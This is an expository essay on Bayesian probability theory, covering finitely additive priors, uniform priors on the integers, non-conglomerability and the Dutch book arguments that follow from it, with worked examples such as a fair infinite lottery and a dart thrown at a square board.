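# Finitely additive priors, non-conglomerability and idealized reasoning agents

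## Probability over infinitely many possibilities

Bayesian decision theory describes how an ideally rational agent forms beliefs and makes choices under uncertainty. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns every event a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's confidence that the event occurs. When the agent learns something, it conditionalizes, which means that its new credence in any claim equals its old credence in that claim conditional on what it has learned. When it has to act, it picks the option with the highest expected utility. This is the sum of the utilities (numerical values) of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Pawitan and Lee explain in *On rereading Savage* (2021), Savage proved that anyone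 whose preferences satisfy seven postulates acts as if maximizing expected utility under a single prior, even if they are unaware of having one.

With infinitely many possibilities, this agent must choose between two rules for adding probabilities, and the weaker rule allows priors with a strange property. The agent can have credence 1/2 in a claim and yet know that any answer to some further question would make it certain of the claim. Bruno de Finetti described this property, called non-conglomerability, in 1930 and was willing to accept it, but *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) calls it absurd.

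### Finite and countable additivity

Events are mutually exclusive if no two of them can occur together. Finite additivity requires that the probability of a union of finitely many mutually exclusive events equal the sum of their probabilities. A fair die shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Countable additivity extends the rule to an endless sequence of mutually exclusive events:

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

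Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so by countable additivity it comes on an odd-numbered toss with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

Suppose an agent gives every positive integer the same probability p. If p is positive, the probabilities sum to infinity. Even finite additivity fails, since with p = 1/1,000 the first 1,001 integers have a total probability above 1. If p is 0, the probabilities sum to 0, but countable additivity requires them to sum to 1, the probability that some integer comes up. So no uniform distribution on the positive integers is countably additive, and a finitely additive one must give each integer probability 0.

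The same difficulty does not arise for a point chosen uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, explain the difference by which sets can be listed in a sequence. Each point of the interval has probability 0, so countable additivity gives probability 0 to every set of points that can be listed this way. But no sequence lists all the points of the interval, so its left half can still have probability 1/2. Every set of integers can be listed in a sequence, so if each integer had probability 0, countable additivity would give every set of integers probability 0 too.

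### How a uniform prior on the integers can exist

The natural way to build a uniform prior is to start with the uniform distribution on the integers from 1 to N and let N grow. At each stage, the probability of a set is its share of the first N integers. This share tends to 1/2 for the even numbers, 1/20 for the multiples of 20, and 0 for any finite set. Mathematicians call the limit the natural density of the set.

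Some sets of integers have no density. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers, 2010) gives the example of the numbers whose first digit is 1. They make up 1/9 of the integers up to 9, 11/19 of those up to 19, 1/9 again of those up to 99 and 111/199 of those up to 199. The share keeps oscillating between 1/9 and a peak that approaches 5/9. A prior over all sets of integers must assign a value to every such set, and all its values together must satisfy finite additivity.

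A free ultrafilter can be used to assign a probability to every set of positive integers. It is a collection of sets of positive integers, called "large" sets, with four properties: no finite set is large, any set that contains a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and exactly one of any set and its complement is large. The probability of a set S is the number L such that, for every margin of error, the values of N for which the share of S among the first N positive integers lies within that margin of L form a large set. The shares of two disjoint sets add up at every N, so their probabilities add up too. Depending on the ultrafilter, the set of numbers that begin with 1 can have any probability from 1/9 to 5/9.

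Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter, but the Axiom of Choice implies that one exists. This axiom of set theory lets one pick a member from each of infinitely many nonempty sets without stating a rule. Kerkvliet and Meester note that a somewhat weaker principle is enough. Lauwers proved that, without some form of choice, the standard axioms of set theory do not imply that there is any finitely additive probability on all sets of integers that gives each integer probability 0.

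The proof uses such a prior to sort the infinite sets of integers into two classes. For an infinite set with members n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < …, it colours alternate blocks of integers, from n₀ up to just before n₁, from n₂ up to just before n₃, and so on. The set goes in the first class if the coloured integers have probability above 1/2, and otherwise in the second. Deleting n₀ swaps the coloured and uncoloured integers, apart from finitely many that have probability 0, so the reduced set falls in the other class. (A probability of exactly 1/2 takes a separate argument.) Every infinite set therefore has infinite subsets in both classes, and the logician Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that without choice one cannot prove that such a sorting exists.

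Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proved that no merely finitely additive prior (one that satisfies finite but not countable additivity) is computable on the spaces statisticians normally use. For the uniform prior on the integers, the reason is that an algorithm has to output an approximate probability after checking whether finitely many integers belong to a set, and those checks give no information about what share of all the integers the set contains.

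Calling a prior on the integers "uniform" does not determine all its probabilities. A textbook theorem gives the probability that two random positive integers share no factor greater than 1 as 6/π², about 0.61. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, showed that the answer depends on what "uniform" requires. If the prior must agree with limiting relative frequencies, the probability is 6/π². If it only has to give a set the same probability after every member is shifted by 1, or only has to give probability 1/k to each class of integers with the same remainder on division by k, the probability can be anything from 0 to 6/π². Kerkvliet and Meester add a requirement, which is roughly that if one keeps a certain share of the integers and then a certain share of those, the two probabilities must multiply. This determines the probability of some sets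 that have no limiting relative frequency. For example, the numbers that begin with 1 have probability log₁₀ 2, about 0.30.

A prior can also be only partly uniform. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, describes an equal mixture of a uniform prior over the positive integers and the prior that gives each n the probability 1/2ⁿ. Under the mixture, 1 has probability 1/4, 2 has 1/8, 3 has 1/16, and so on. These probabilities sum to 1/2, although the set of all positive integers has probability 1. The remaining 1/2 comes from the uniform prior, which gives each individual integer probability 0. Every finitely additive prior splits uniquely into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part, which in this example is the uniform half.

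### Improper priors and primitive conditional probability

Statisticians who want to treat infinitely many hypotheses alike often use an improper prior instead. It assigns non-negative weights whose total is infinite, for instance weight 1 to every positive integer. The weights obey countable additivity, but they are not probabilities, because no rescaling brings their total to 1. They can still be used for learning, since Bayes' rule only requires multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gives the data. If hypothesis n gives the data probability 1/2ⁿ, the new weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1 and form an ordinary probability distribution. If all hypotheses give the data the same probability, the weights remain improper.

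Alfréd Rényi published axioms in 1955 that allow improper priors. Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on these axioms but abandoned them in 1973 because of the marginalization paradoxes, in which two apparently sound calculations from the same improper prior yield different posteriors. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017) argue in *Improper posteriors are not improper* that Lindley abandoned them too soon, since the conflict is only apparent and Rényi's theory can explain it.

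*On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) describes how Rényi took conditional probability as fundamental. Finitely additive priors require the same approach, because the usual definition, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), gives 0/0 when B has probability 0. Under a uniform prior on the integers, every finite set has probability 0, so this definition would give an agent that learns "the number is 3 or 5" no new credences to adopt.

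The remedy is to take P(A | B) as primitive and define it for every possible B, subject to two conditions. First, for each fixed B, P(· | B) is a finitely additive probability with P(B | B) = 1. Second, P(A and B | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C) whenever these terms are defined. Where P(B) is positive, P(A | B) equals the usual ratio P(A and B) / P(B). Where P(B) is 0, the agent has to supply information that its unconditional credences do not contain. A fair-minded agent will set P(3 | 3 or 5) = 1/2, but 9/10 would fit the same unconditional credences.

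### Conglomerability and disintegrability

A partition is a set of mutually exclusive events, its cells, exactly one of which is true. One can think of it as a question and of the cells as the possible answers. A prior is conglomerable in a partition if, whenever the conditional probability of a claim A lies between two bounds a and b in every cell, P(A) lies between a and b too. For a partition into finitely many cells B₁, …, Bₖ this always holds, and the proof takes two lines:

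P(A) = P(A and B₁) + … + P(A and Bₖ) = P(A | B₁)P(B₁) + … + P(A | Bₖ)P(Bₖ).

The weights P(Bᵢ) are non-negative and sum to 1, so P(A) is an average of numbers between a and b.

When there are countably infinitely many cells, the first equality follows from countable additivity, so a countably additive prior is conglomerable in every countable partition. The proof does not cover partitions with uncountably many cells, because there is no such sum over them. Under a merely finitely additive prior, the weights may sum to less than 1, or may all be 0, and then the sum need not equal P(A). P(A) may still lie between the bounds, but finite additivity does not guarantee it.

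Disintegrability is the property that P(A) equals the average of the conditional probabilities P(A | Bᵢ), weighted by the agent's credences over the cells. When these weights are not a sum of point probabilities, the average is an integral with respect to a finitely additive prior. Disintegrability implies conglomerability, since an average always lies within the range of the values averaged. In *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* (1975), Lester Dubins proved the converse for a form of conglomerability that applies to random quantities, numbers whose value depends on the outcome: if a quantity's expectation is non-negative in every cell, its overall expectation must be non-negative too. De Finetti's original condition concerns only events and is weaker, as *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*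 (2016) points out. Dubins also showed that, in certain partitions, some finitely additive priors cannot be closely approximated by any disintegrable prior.

### Why de Finetti and Savage stopped at finite additivity

De Finetti treated an agent's credence in an event as the price at which the agent will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit of money if the event occurs. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose that A and B are mutually exclusive and that an agent has credence 0.3 in each but only 0.5 in "A or B". The agent will buy tickets on A and on B from a bookmaker for 0.3 each, and sell the bookmaker a ticket on "A or B" for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.1.

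De Finetti called credences coherent if no finite set of bets makes a Dutch book against them. He proved that credences over a class of events closed under "not" and "or" are coherent exactly when they are finitely additive and give the certain event probability 1. Countable additivity does not follow. An agent with a uniform prior on the integers would give away, for each integer, a ticket that pays 1 if that integer is the true one. If it gave away all the tickets, it would be certain to lose 1, but after giving away any finite number it might still lose nothing. In *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012), Regazzini explains that infinite sets of bets do not belong in the definition because defining the agent's gain from them requires extra conditions foreign to the ordinary meaning of probability. Coherence does not require disintegrability either, as Regazzini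 remarks in *A Conversation with Eugenio Regazzini* (2012).

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet objected in print in 1930, and Regazzini reconstructs the exchange. Fréchet was willing to adopt countable additivity by definition, as the founders of measure theory had done, and to leave awkward events without a probability. De Finetti replied that probability already has a meaning, so its properties must be proved, not set by convention. Fréchet then tried a proof from frequencies. He reasoned that because the frequencies of the outcomes in any n trials sum to 1, the probabilities they estimate must also sum to 1. De Finetti answered with a counterexample in which someone repeatedly draws integers under a uniform prior. With probability 1 the first n draws all differ, so each number drawn has frequency 1/n. This frequency tends to 0 as n grows, although the frequencies sum to 1 at every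 stage.

De Finetti also objected to what countable additivity requires of belief. If infinitely many probabilities sum to 1, some finite number of them must already sum to at least 0.99. The prior 1/2ⁿ puts more than 99% of the agent's credence on the first seven integers. The prior 1/(n(n+1)) falls off far more slowly, but it still puts 99% on the first 99. However evenly the agent tries to spread its credence, it must treat all but a finite set of integers as nearly negligible. De Finetti saw no reason why rationality should demand this of an agent with no information favouring any integer over another.

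Savage agreed about the axiom, writing that "it is a little better not to assume countable additivity as a postulate". His postulates guarantee only that a prior is finitely additive, and he knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity. Pawitan and Lee recall that even Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms made countable additivity standard, conceded that it is "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning".

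Savage also had a technical motive. He wanted every set of states of the world to have a probability. A finitely additive prior can extend the ordinary notion of length to all sets of real numbers, and he believed that no countably additive prior could. Liu finds this inconclusive, because whether a countably additive extension exists depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts, and because a theory of decision loses little by ignoring sets too irregular to have a length. Savage also didn't fully agree with de Finetti about uniformity. He acknowledged a strong intuition in favour of uniform distributions on the integers, but thought one might fairly call it "flagrantly ad hoc" to postulate that the agent can always divide the possibilities into equally probable parts.

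Adding countable additivity to Savage's system takes one more postulate, which Liu adapts from work by C. Villegas in 1964. If a sequence of events grows towards a limit, and the agent considers none of them more probable than some event B, then it must not consider the limit more probable than B. A uniform prior on the positive integers violates this postulate. For every n, the set of integers from 1 to n is no more probable than an impossible event, but the limit of these sets is the set of all positive integers, which is certain.

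## A fair lottery on the positive integers

A lottery draws one positive integer, and the agent adopts a uniform prior P, under which "odd" has probability 1/2. If the agent learns that the number belongs to some finite set, it assigns each member of that set equal probability, so each member of a three-element set gets 1/3.

### Regrouping the integers

The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, sort the integers into cells of three:

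{1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, {7, 14, 16}, …

The kth cell contains 2k − 1, 4k − 2 and 4k. The first members are all the odd numbers, the second are the even numbers not divisible by 4, and the third are the multiples of 4, so every positive integer belongs to exactly one cell. Each cell has one odd member and two even ones, so the agent's credence in "odd" conditional on any cell is 1/3, although its unconditional credence is 1/2.

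This cannot happen with finitely many tickets. If there are only 12, the first three cells are complete and use up all the even numbers, which leaves 7, 9 and 11 without partners. These three form a fourth cell in which "odd" is certain, and the weighted average is the correct 9/12 × 1/3 + 3/12 × 1 = 1/2. With 4m tickets, m odd numbers are left over, which is always a quarter of the total. But any given odd number gets its two even partners once m is large enough. In the infinite lottery every odd number has its partners, so there is no leftover cell to raise the average from 1/3 to 1/2.

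If each cell instead contains one odd number and four even ones, as in {1, 2, 4, 6, 8} and {3, 10, 12, 14, 16}, the conditional probability of "odd" is 1/5. In general, cells with *a* odd numbers and *b* − *a* even ones give it a conditional probability of *a*/*b*. So for any rational number strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can find a question before the draw whose answer, whatever it is, will bring its credence in "odd" to that number.

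If the cells are infinite, the probability of "odd" can also be 0 in every cell or 1 in every cell. For each odd number m, let one cell be {m, 2m, 4m, 8m, …}. These cells form a partition because every positive integer is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (possibly 1). If the agent also treats the members of an infinite cell alike, each member has conditional probability 0. The only odd member of each cell is m, so "odd" has probability 0 in every cell. If we swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, each cell has only one even member, so "odd" has probability 1 in every cell.

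A regrouping works like a change of labels. If the integers are listed in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5, 10, 12, … and renumbered by their place in the list, the odd numbers become 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on, a set with probability 1/3 under a uniform prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* notes that in a fair lottery with 90 tickets, relabelling the tickets leaves the probability of every event unchanged. No finitely additive prior on all sets of integers is unchanged by every relabelling. Relabelling can turn the odd numbers into the even ones, so each set would need probability 1/2. It can also turn the odd numbers into the multiples of 3, into the numbers that leave remainder 1 on division by 3, or into those that leave remainder 2. Those three sets would then have probability 1/2 each, for a total of 3/2 instead of 1. The probability of 1/2 for "odd" therefore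 depends on the usual order of counting as well as on fairness between individual tickets.

### A countable Dutch book

De Finetti accepted that an agent with a uniform prior would give away a ticket on any integer. One could reply that an agent need not take a bet it can lose but cannot win. This reply does not apply to the bets that Arntzenius and colleagues describe, because the agent can win each of them. In their story, God picks one of infinitely many numbered planets. The archangel Gabriel considers every planet equally likely, and Satan offers him a bet on each. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n, and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ.

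Under the uniform prior, Gabriel loses bet n with probability 0, so its expected value is 1/2ⁿ dollars. If he accepts the first N bets, he wins them all with probability 1 and gains 1 − 1/2ᴺ dollars. Every further bet looks like an improvement. But if he accepts all of the bets and God picks planet m, he pays $2 on bet m and wins only 1 − 1/2ᵐ dollars on the others. His net loss is 1 + 1/2ᵐ dollars, which is $1.50 for planet 1, $1.25 for planet 2, and more than $1 for every planet.

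No finite set of these bets guarantees a loss, so Gabriel's credences are coherent in de Finetti's sense. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that the full set of bets ruins him, but they do not consider him irrational.

The construction works against every violation of countable additivity. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* develops a version suggested by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose the probabilities of the cells of a countable partition sum to 1 − ε, with ε > 0. For each cell i, the agent sells a ticket that pays $1 if that cell is true, and charges ε/3ⁱ more than the price it considers fair. The surcharges sum to ε/2, so the agent takes in 1 − ε/2 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses ε/2 dollars. With Liu's equal mixture of a uniform prior and the prior 1/2ⁿ, ε is 1/2, so the agent would take in 75 cents, pay out a dollar and lose 25 cents.

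The surcharge helps answer the objection that this kind of argument proves too much. In 1999 the philosopher Jon Williamson gave a Dutch book argument for countable additivity in which the agent accepts bets at exactly fair prices. Easwaran points out that this argument also rules out the uniform distribution on an interval, which hardly anyone wants to give up, because an agent with that distribution would give away a ticket on every point. If the agent insists on a surcharge, however small, the book against the interval fails because uncountably many positive surcharges add up to an infinite payment to the agent, but the book against the integer lottery still works. Easwaran also proves that no such book exists against a countably additive agent, as long as only a finite amount of money changes hands.

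### Infinitesimal probabilities

One might blame these results on giving probability 0 to something that can happen. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. A fair lottery can then give each ticket the same infinitesimal probability u. The advantage is that "the number is 3 or 5" has probability 2u, so the ordinary ratio formula gives P(3 | 3 or 5) = u/2u = 1/2 without the agent having to supply extra information.

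Using infinitesimal probabilities doesn't affect the regrouping. The cell {1, 2, 4} has probability 3u, so the probability of "odd" given that cell is u/(3u) = 1/3, and the same holds in every other cell. The unconditional probability of "odd" is still 1/2, or differs from it by an infinitesimal. If anything, infinitesimals make the conflict harder to avoid, because the conditional probability of 1/3 now follows from the agent's unconditional credences. Pruss (2012), in *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries*, counts non-conglomerability among the paradoxes of such a lottery.

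Gabriel's bets still look favourable to him. In the original story, he considers each planet's chance infinitesimal. The expected value of bet n is (1 − u)/2ⁿ − 2u, which is positive because u is smaller than any ordinary fraction. The payments depend only on which planet God picks, so Gabriel loses exactly as much as before. Any finite number of infinitesimals adds up to another infinitesimal, so adding the tickets' probabilities one by one never brings the total near 1, just as when each probability is 0. *Infinite lotteries and infinitesimal probabilities* (Pruss 2012) shows that even Dubins's example, in which the result of a lottery makes the agent all but certain how a coin landed, still works with infinitesimal probabilities.

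Pruss (2014) raises a further objection in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, and Easwaran extends it to lotteries in which each ticket has probability 0. If a second lottery gives ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ, every ticket is more likely to win it than to win the fair lottery. Every ticket-holder would therefore rather be in the second lottery, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran proposes the general principle that no probability function can give every cell of a partition a higher probability than another probability function does. He shows that, among real-valued probability functions, this principle rules out exactly those that violate countable additivity.

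It is doubtful that Easwaran's principle should persuade anyone who accepts the fair lottery. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, prove that the principle is equivalent to disintegrability in any countable partition whose cells all have positive probability, and so is stronger than conglomerability. An agent that tolerates failures of conglomerability has therefore accepted violations of the principle.

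### How large the failure can be

The uniform prior is not a special case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, showed that every merely finitely additive prior defined on a sigma-field is non-conglomerable in some countable partition, and they found how bad the failure can get. (A sigma-field is a collection of events closed under "not" and under unions of countably many events.)

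Their result uses the split of a prior into a countably additive part C and a purely finitely additive part D, which the mathematicians Kôsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt had established in 1952:

P = αC + βD, with α + β = 1.

The weights α and β are non-negative. "Purely" means that the only non-negative, countably additive function that never exceeds D is 0 everywhere. The uniform prior meets this condition. Any such function must give each integer 0, because the uniform prior does, and countable additivity then forces it to give every set of integers 0.

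Schervish and colleagues equivalently call a probability D purely finitely additive if, for every ε > 0, some countable partition has cells whose D-probabilities sum to less than ε. Under the uniform prior, the probabilities of the single integers sum to 0. When P is a mixture, its countably additive part has weight α = 1 − β and distributes all of that weight over the cells of any countable partition, so the cells' probabilities under P sum to at least α.

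The theorem concerns the gap between the probability of an event E and its conditional probabilities in the cells h₁, h₂, … of a countable partition. If P(E) exceeds P(E | hᵢ) by more than b in every cell, then b is at most β. The proof is short:

1. Since P(E | hᵢ) < P(E) − b, multiplying by P(hᵢ) gives P(E and hᵢ) ≤ (P(E) − b)P(hᵢ).
2. The P(hᵢ) sum to at most 1, so the P(E and hᵢ) sum to at most P(E) − b.
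3. The events "not E", "E and h₁", "E and h₂", … also form a countable partition, so their probabilities sum to at least 1 − β. By step 2, they sum to at most (1 − P(E)) + (P(E) − b) = 1 − b.
4. Hence 1 − β ≤ 1 − b, and b ≤ β.

The same argument applied to "not E" covers the case in which the conditional probabilities of E are all higher than its unconditional probability. Therefore, if the purely finitely additive part of an agent's prior has weight 0.01, the conditional probabilities cannot all be more than 0.01 above the unconditional probability, or all more than 0.01 below it.

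The bound is also sharp, since on a sigma-field some event and some countable partition produce a gap as close to β as one likes. For the uniform prior, β is 1. For example, the event "not a multiple of 20" has probability 0.95, but if the positive integers are partitioned into cells that each contain one non-multiple of 20 and 99 multiples, its probability given any cell is only 0.01.

Liu's mixture, with β = 1/2, illustrates the idea behind the general proof. Let E contain the integers above 20 that are not multiples of 20. The uniform half of the prior alone gives E a probability of 1/2 × 19/20 = 0.475. Now form these cells:

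- 1 to 20, together with 21 to 39 and 41 to 59
- 40, together with 61 to 79
- 60, together with 81 to 99
- 80, together with 101 to 119, and so on

Each cell is finite, so the uniform half of the prior gives it probability 0, and only the other half affects the conditional probabilities. In that half, each integer is twice as probable as the next, so the numbers from 61 to 79 together are less than a millionth as probable as 40. The same calculation applies in the other cells. The agent's credence in E is above 0.475, but it would fall below one in a million if the agent learned which cell the number is in, whichever cell that is. Replacing 20 with a larger number brings the gap between these credences as close to 1/2 as desired. Every cell has positive probability, so the result doesn't depend on conditioning on events of probability 0.

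Schervish and colleagues follow the same plan for any prior with infinitely many different probability values. They build E from pieces whose probabilities add up to very little, although E itself has a probability of nearly β. They keep a few pieces outside E that carry nearly all of the countably additive part, as the numbers from 1 to 20 do in the example. They also keep infinitely many other events with positive probability outside E, like 40, 60 and 80. They then group the pieces into cells so that, within each cell, the part inside E is far less probable than the part outside it.

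Some priors take only finitely many values. For example, a free ultrafilter defines a prior that gives probability 1 to every set in the ultrafilter and 0 to every other set. A prior with finitely many values cannot give positive probability to infinitely many cells, so the proof must use conditional probabilities given events of probability 0. If the prior is defined on all sets and these conditional probabilities are consistent with one another, the bound is again sharp.

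The guarantee that conglomerability fails assumes a sigma-field, so an agent could try to avoid the failure by assigning probabilities to fewer events. But every finitely additive prior on a smaller collection can be extended to all sets, and the agent would have to refuse every such extension. Schervish and colleagues add that even on smaller collections, some priors fail conglomerability to the maximum degree.

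The theorem rules out a merely finitely additive prior that is conglomerable in every countable partition, but for any finite list of partitions, Schervish and colleagues describe one that is conglomerable in all of them. Mixing two priors can destroy conglomerability in a partition where both have it, or create it in a partition where both lack it.

### From non-conglomerability to a sure loss

Gabriel's bets exploit the low total probability of the individual integers. In *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book* (1983), Seidenfeld and Schervish exploited non-conglomerability directly, with an argument that Stewart and Nielsen restate. The argument uses called-off bets, which are cancelled and refunded unless a stated condition holds. An agent whose credence in A given B is 1/3 considers 1/3 a fair price for a ticket that is refunded if B is false and otherwise pays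 1 if A is true.

In the lottery with cells of three, the agent buys a ticket on "odd" for 1/2. For each cell, it also sells a ticket on "odd" for 1/3, called off unless the number is in that cell. Whatever the number is, exactly one of these sales goes ahead. If the number is odd, the agent gains 1/2 on the ticket it bought and loses 2/3 on the one it sold. If the number is even, it loses 1/2 and gains 1/3. Either way, it loses 1/6 overall.

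Only two bets take effect, so this loss does not come from adding up infinitely many payments. But the agent must agree in advance to infinitely many conditional sales, and de Finetti, who limited coherence to finite sets of bets, could object to that. The objection is harder to make if the agent makes its second bet only after learning the cell. In that case, an agent that conditionalizes buys a ticket for 1/2, learns the cell and sells the ticket back for 1/3. Both are ordinary trades, though the bookmaker has to know how the agent will respond to learning each possible cell.

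Seidenfeld and Schervish also drew a consequence for choices that don't involve a bookmaker. Ordinarily, an agent that would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question should prefer it before knowing the answer. Suppose the agent can have either 40 cents for certain or a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd. Before it learns which cell the number is in, it values the ticket at 50 cents and prefers the ticket. Whichever cell it then learns, it values the ticket at about 33 cents and prefers the 40 cents. An agent with non-conglomerable credences therefore cannot rely on this kind of reasoning by cases.

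### Comparisons of confidence without numbers

All these results use numerical degrees of belief. DiBella (2018), in *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability*, obtains a similar conflict for an agent that only makes comparisons, such as being at least as confident in A given B as in C given D. The comparisons follow axioms that the mathematician Bernard Koopman published in 1940. DiBella uses two independent fair lotteries on the positive integers, as does an older numerical example that Schervish and colleagues credit to Paul Lévy. Lévy's example concerns the claim that the second number drawn is higher than the first. Given any first number, only finitely many second numbers make the claim false, so the claim has probability 1. Given any second number, only finitely many first numbers make it true, so the claim has probability 0.

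Comparisons of confidence lead to the same difficulty. Take the claim that the second number is higher than the first. If the first number is 5, the claim is false when the second number is between 1 and 5 and true when it is between 6 and 10, which is just as likely. So the agent is at least as confident in the claim as it is that a given ticket will win a fair two-ticket lottery. This holds for every first number, since there are always enough higher numbers. If instead the second number is 5, the claim is true only when the first number is between 1 and 4, and the ranges from 5 to 8 and from 9 to 12 are each just as likely. So the agent is no more confident in the claim than it is that a given ticket will win a fair three-ticket lottery. This holds for every second number.

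If the agent's comparisons were conglomerable in both partitions, it would be at least as confident in the claim as in a one-in-two chance, and no more confident than in a one-in-three chance. This is impossible, so conglomerability fails in at least one partition. Since the agent has no numerical credences, replacing real numbers with infinitesimals cannot prevent this failure.

De Finetti thought that non-conglomerability only appears to conflict with deductive logic. DiBella connects this with de Finetti's view that credences are ultimately betting prices, since a strange pattern of prices need not be a fault in reasoning. DiBella instead treats comparative confidence as an attitude the agent really has. Non-conglomerability then violates a close counterpart of proof by cases, the rule that if an agent has at least a certain degree of confidence in a claim given each possible case, it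 should have at least that degree of confidence in the claim overall. This makes the fair lottery look worse than on de Finetti's view, although someone who accepts the lottery can still deny that the rule holds for infinitely many cases.

In a later paper, *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, DiBella argues that those who reject the lottery also face a problem. DiBella assumes Villegas's postulate, the comparative counterpart of countable additivity, and that an agent is never at least as confident in an impossible claim as in a possible one. Together with standard axioms for comparisons, these assumptions rule out a fair lottery on the integers, but they also rule out a uniform choice of a point from the interval between 0 and 1.

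To see why, let B be the set of points strictly between 0 and 1. For any c in B, the set of points from 0 up to but not including c is no more probable than B, because replacing 0 with the equally likely point c gives a subset of B. As c approaches 1, these sets grow to include every point from 0 up to but not including 1. By Villegas's postulate, this limit should also be no more probable than B. But it contains all of B and the point 0, which is a genuine possibility, so it should be more probable than B.

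The standard numerical distribution avoids this argument because it gives the point 0 the same probability as an impossible event. A defender of countable additivity can therefore accept a fair lottery on the interval and reject one on the integers, but only if they deny that an agent must be more confident in a possible point than in an impossible event.

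## A dart thrown at a square: failures that countable additivity does not prevent

In a blog post, Pruss (2012) calls non-conglomerability "pathological" and defines it only for partitions whose cells all have positive probability. Countable additivity rules it out on that definition, because such a partition is always countable. At most 10 mutually exclusive events can each have probability 1/10 or more, at most 100 can each have probability 1/100 or more, and so on. But some questions, such as the exact horizontal position of a dart that lands at random on a square board, have uncountably many possible answers, and each answer may have probability 0.

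### One line, one stray point

Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Gretel, who is blindfolded, throws the dart. Suppose that her prior is uniform and countably additive, so that the probability of a region is its share of the board's area. Her conditional credences also satisfy a mild assumption. For any point b and any vertical line L,

P(b | b or L) < 0.999.

In other words, if she learned that the dart hit either b or some point of L, she would not be almost certain that it hit b. The argument then has four steps:

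1. Cut the board into 1,001 vertical strips. At least one has probability below 0.001, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Call it R. With a uniform prior, R could have a width, and so a probability, of 0.0005.
2. Pair each vertical line in R with one point outside R, so that every outside point has exactly one partner. This is possible because a line segment has as many points as a square. Roughly, a single decimal can encode two coordinates by alternating their digits.
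3. Let each cell consist of one line in R and its partner point. Every point of the board belongs to exactly one cell.
4. Given a cell, the dart misses R only if it hit the partner point, which by assumption has conditional probability below 0.999. So P(R | cell) is above 0.001 in every cell, although P(R) is below 0.001.

The gap can be much larger if Gretel treats the points of any finite set alike. If she learns that the dart hit b or one of n particular points on L, she gives b probability 1/(n + 1), and including the rest of L among the possibilities cannot raise that probability. This holds for every n, so P(b | b or L) is 0. Her credence in the strip is then 0.0005 before she learns the cell and 1 afterwards, whichever cell it is.

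The assumption excludes some priors. If a point b has positive probability, there is still a vertical line L with probability 0, so P(b | b or L) is 1. But any prior that spreads its probability at all smoothly over the board satisfies the assumption.

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a stranger board, based on a construction by Wacław Sierpiński. Almost all of every vertical line is black, and almost all of every horizontal line is white. Hansel learns which vertical line the dart hit and bets on black, while Gretel learns the horizontal line and bets on white. Each stands to win $1 or lose $2, and exactly one of them wins, so together they always lose $1. This board requires the Axiom of Choice and the continuum hypothesis, which says that every uncountable set of real numbers is as large as the set of all real numbers. Its black region is also too irregular to have an area, so Gretel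 could decline to have any credence in "black". That reason does not apply to the strip, which is an ordinary rectangle.

Gretel's credences also expose her to a sure loss. Suppose her credence in the strip is 1 given any cell. She sells a ticket that pays $1 if the dart hit the strip for 1 cent, 20 times what she thinks it is worth. For each cell, she also agrees to buy an identical ticket for 99 cents if the dart is in that cell. Only one of these purchases goes ahead, and its payout cancels the payout on the ticket she sold, so she loses 98 cents.

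Gretel considers each of these bets strictly favourable. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* that the protection Easwaran proved for countably additive agents does not extend to called-off bets.

### Partitions of every uncountable size

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extended their 1984 theorem on countable partitions to uncountable ones in *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016). Let κ be the size of some uncountable set. Suppose κ mutually exclusive events each have probability 0 but their union has positive probability, which violates a version of additivity for collections of size κ. Then the agent's conditional probabilities are not conglomerable in some partition with at most κ cells. For the dart, the events can be the single points of the board.

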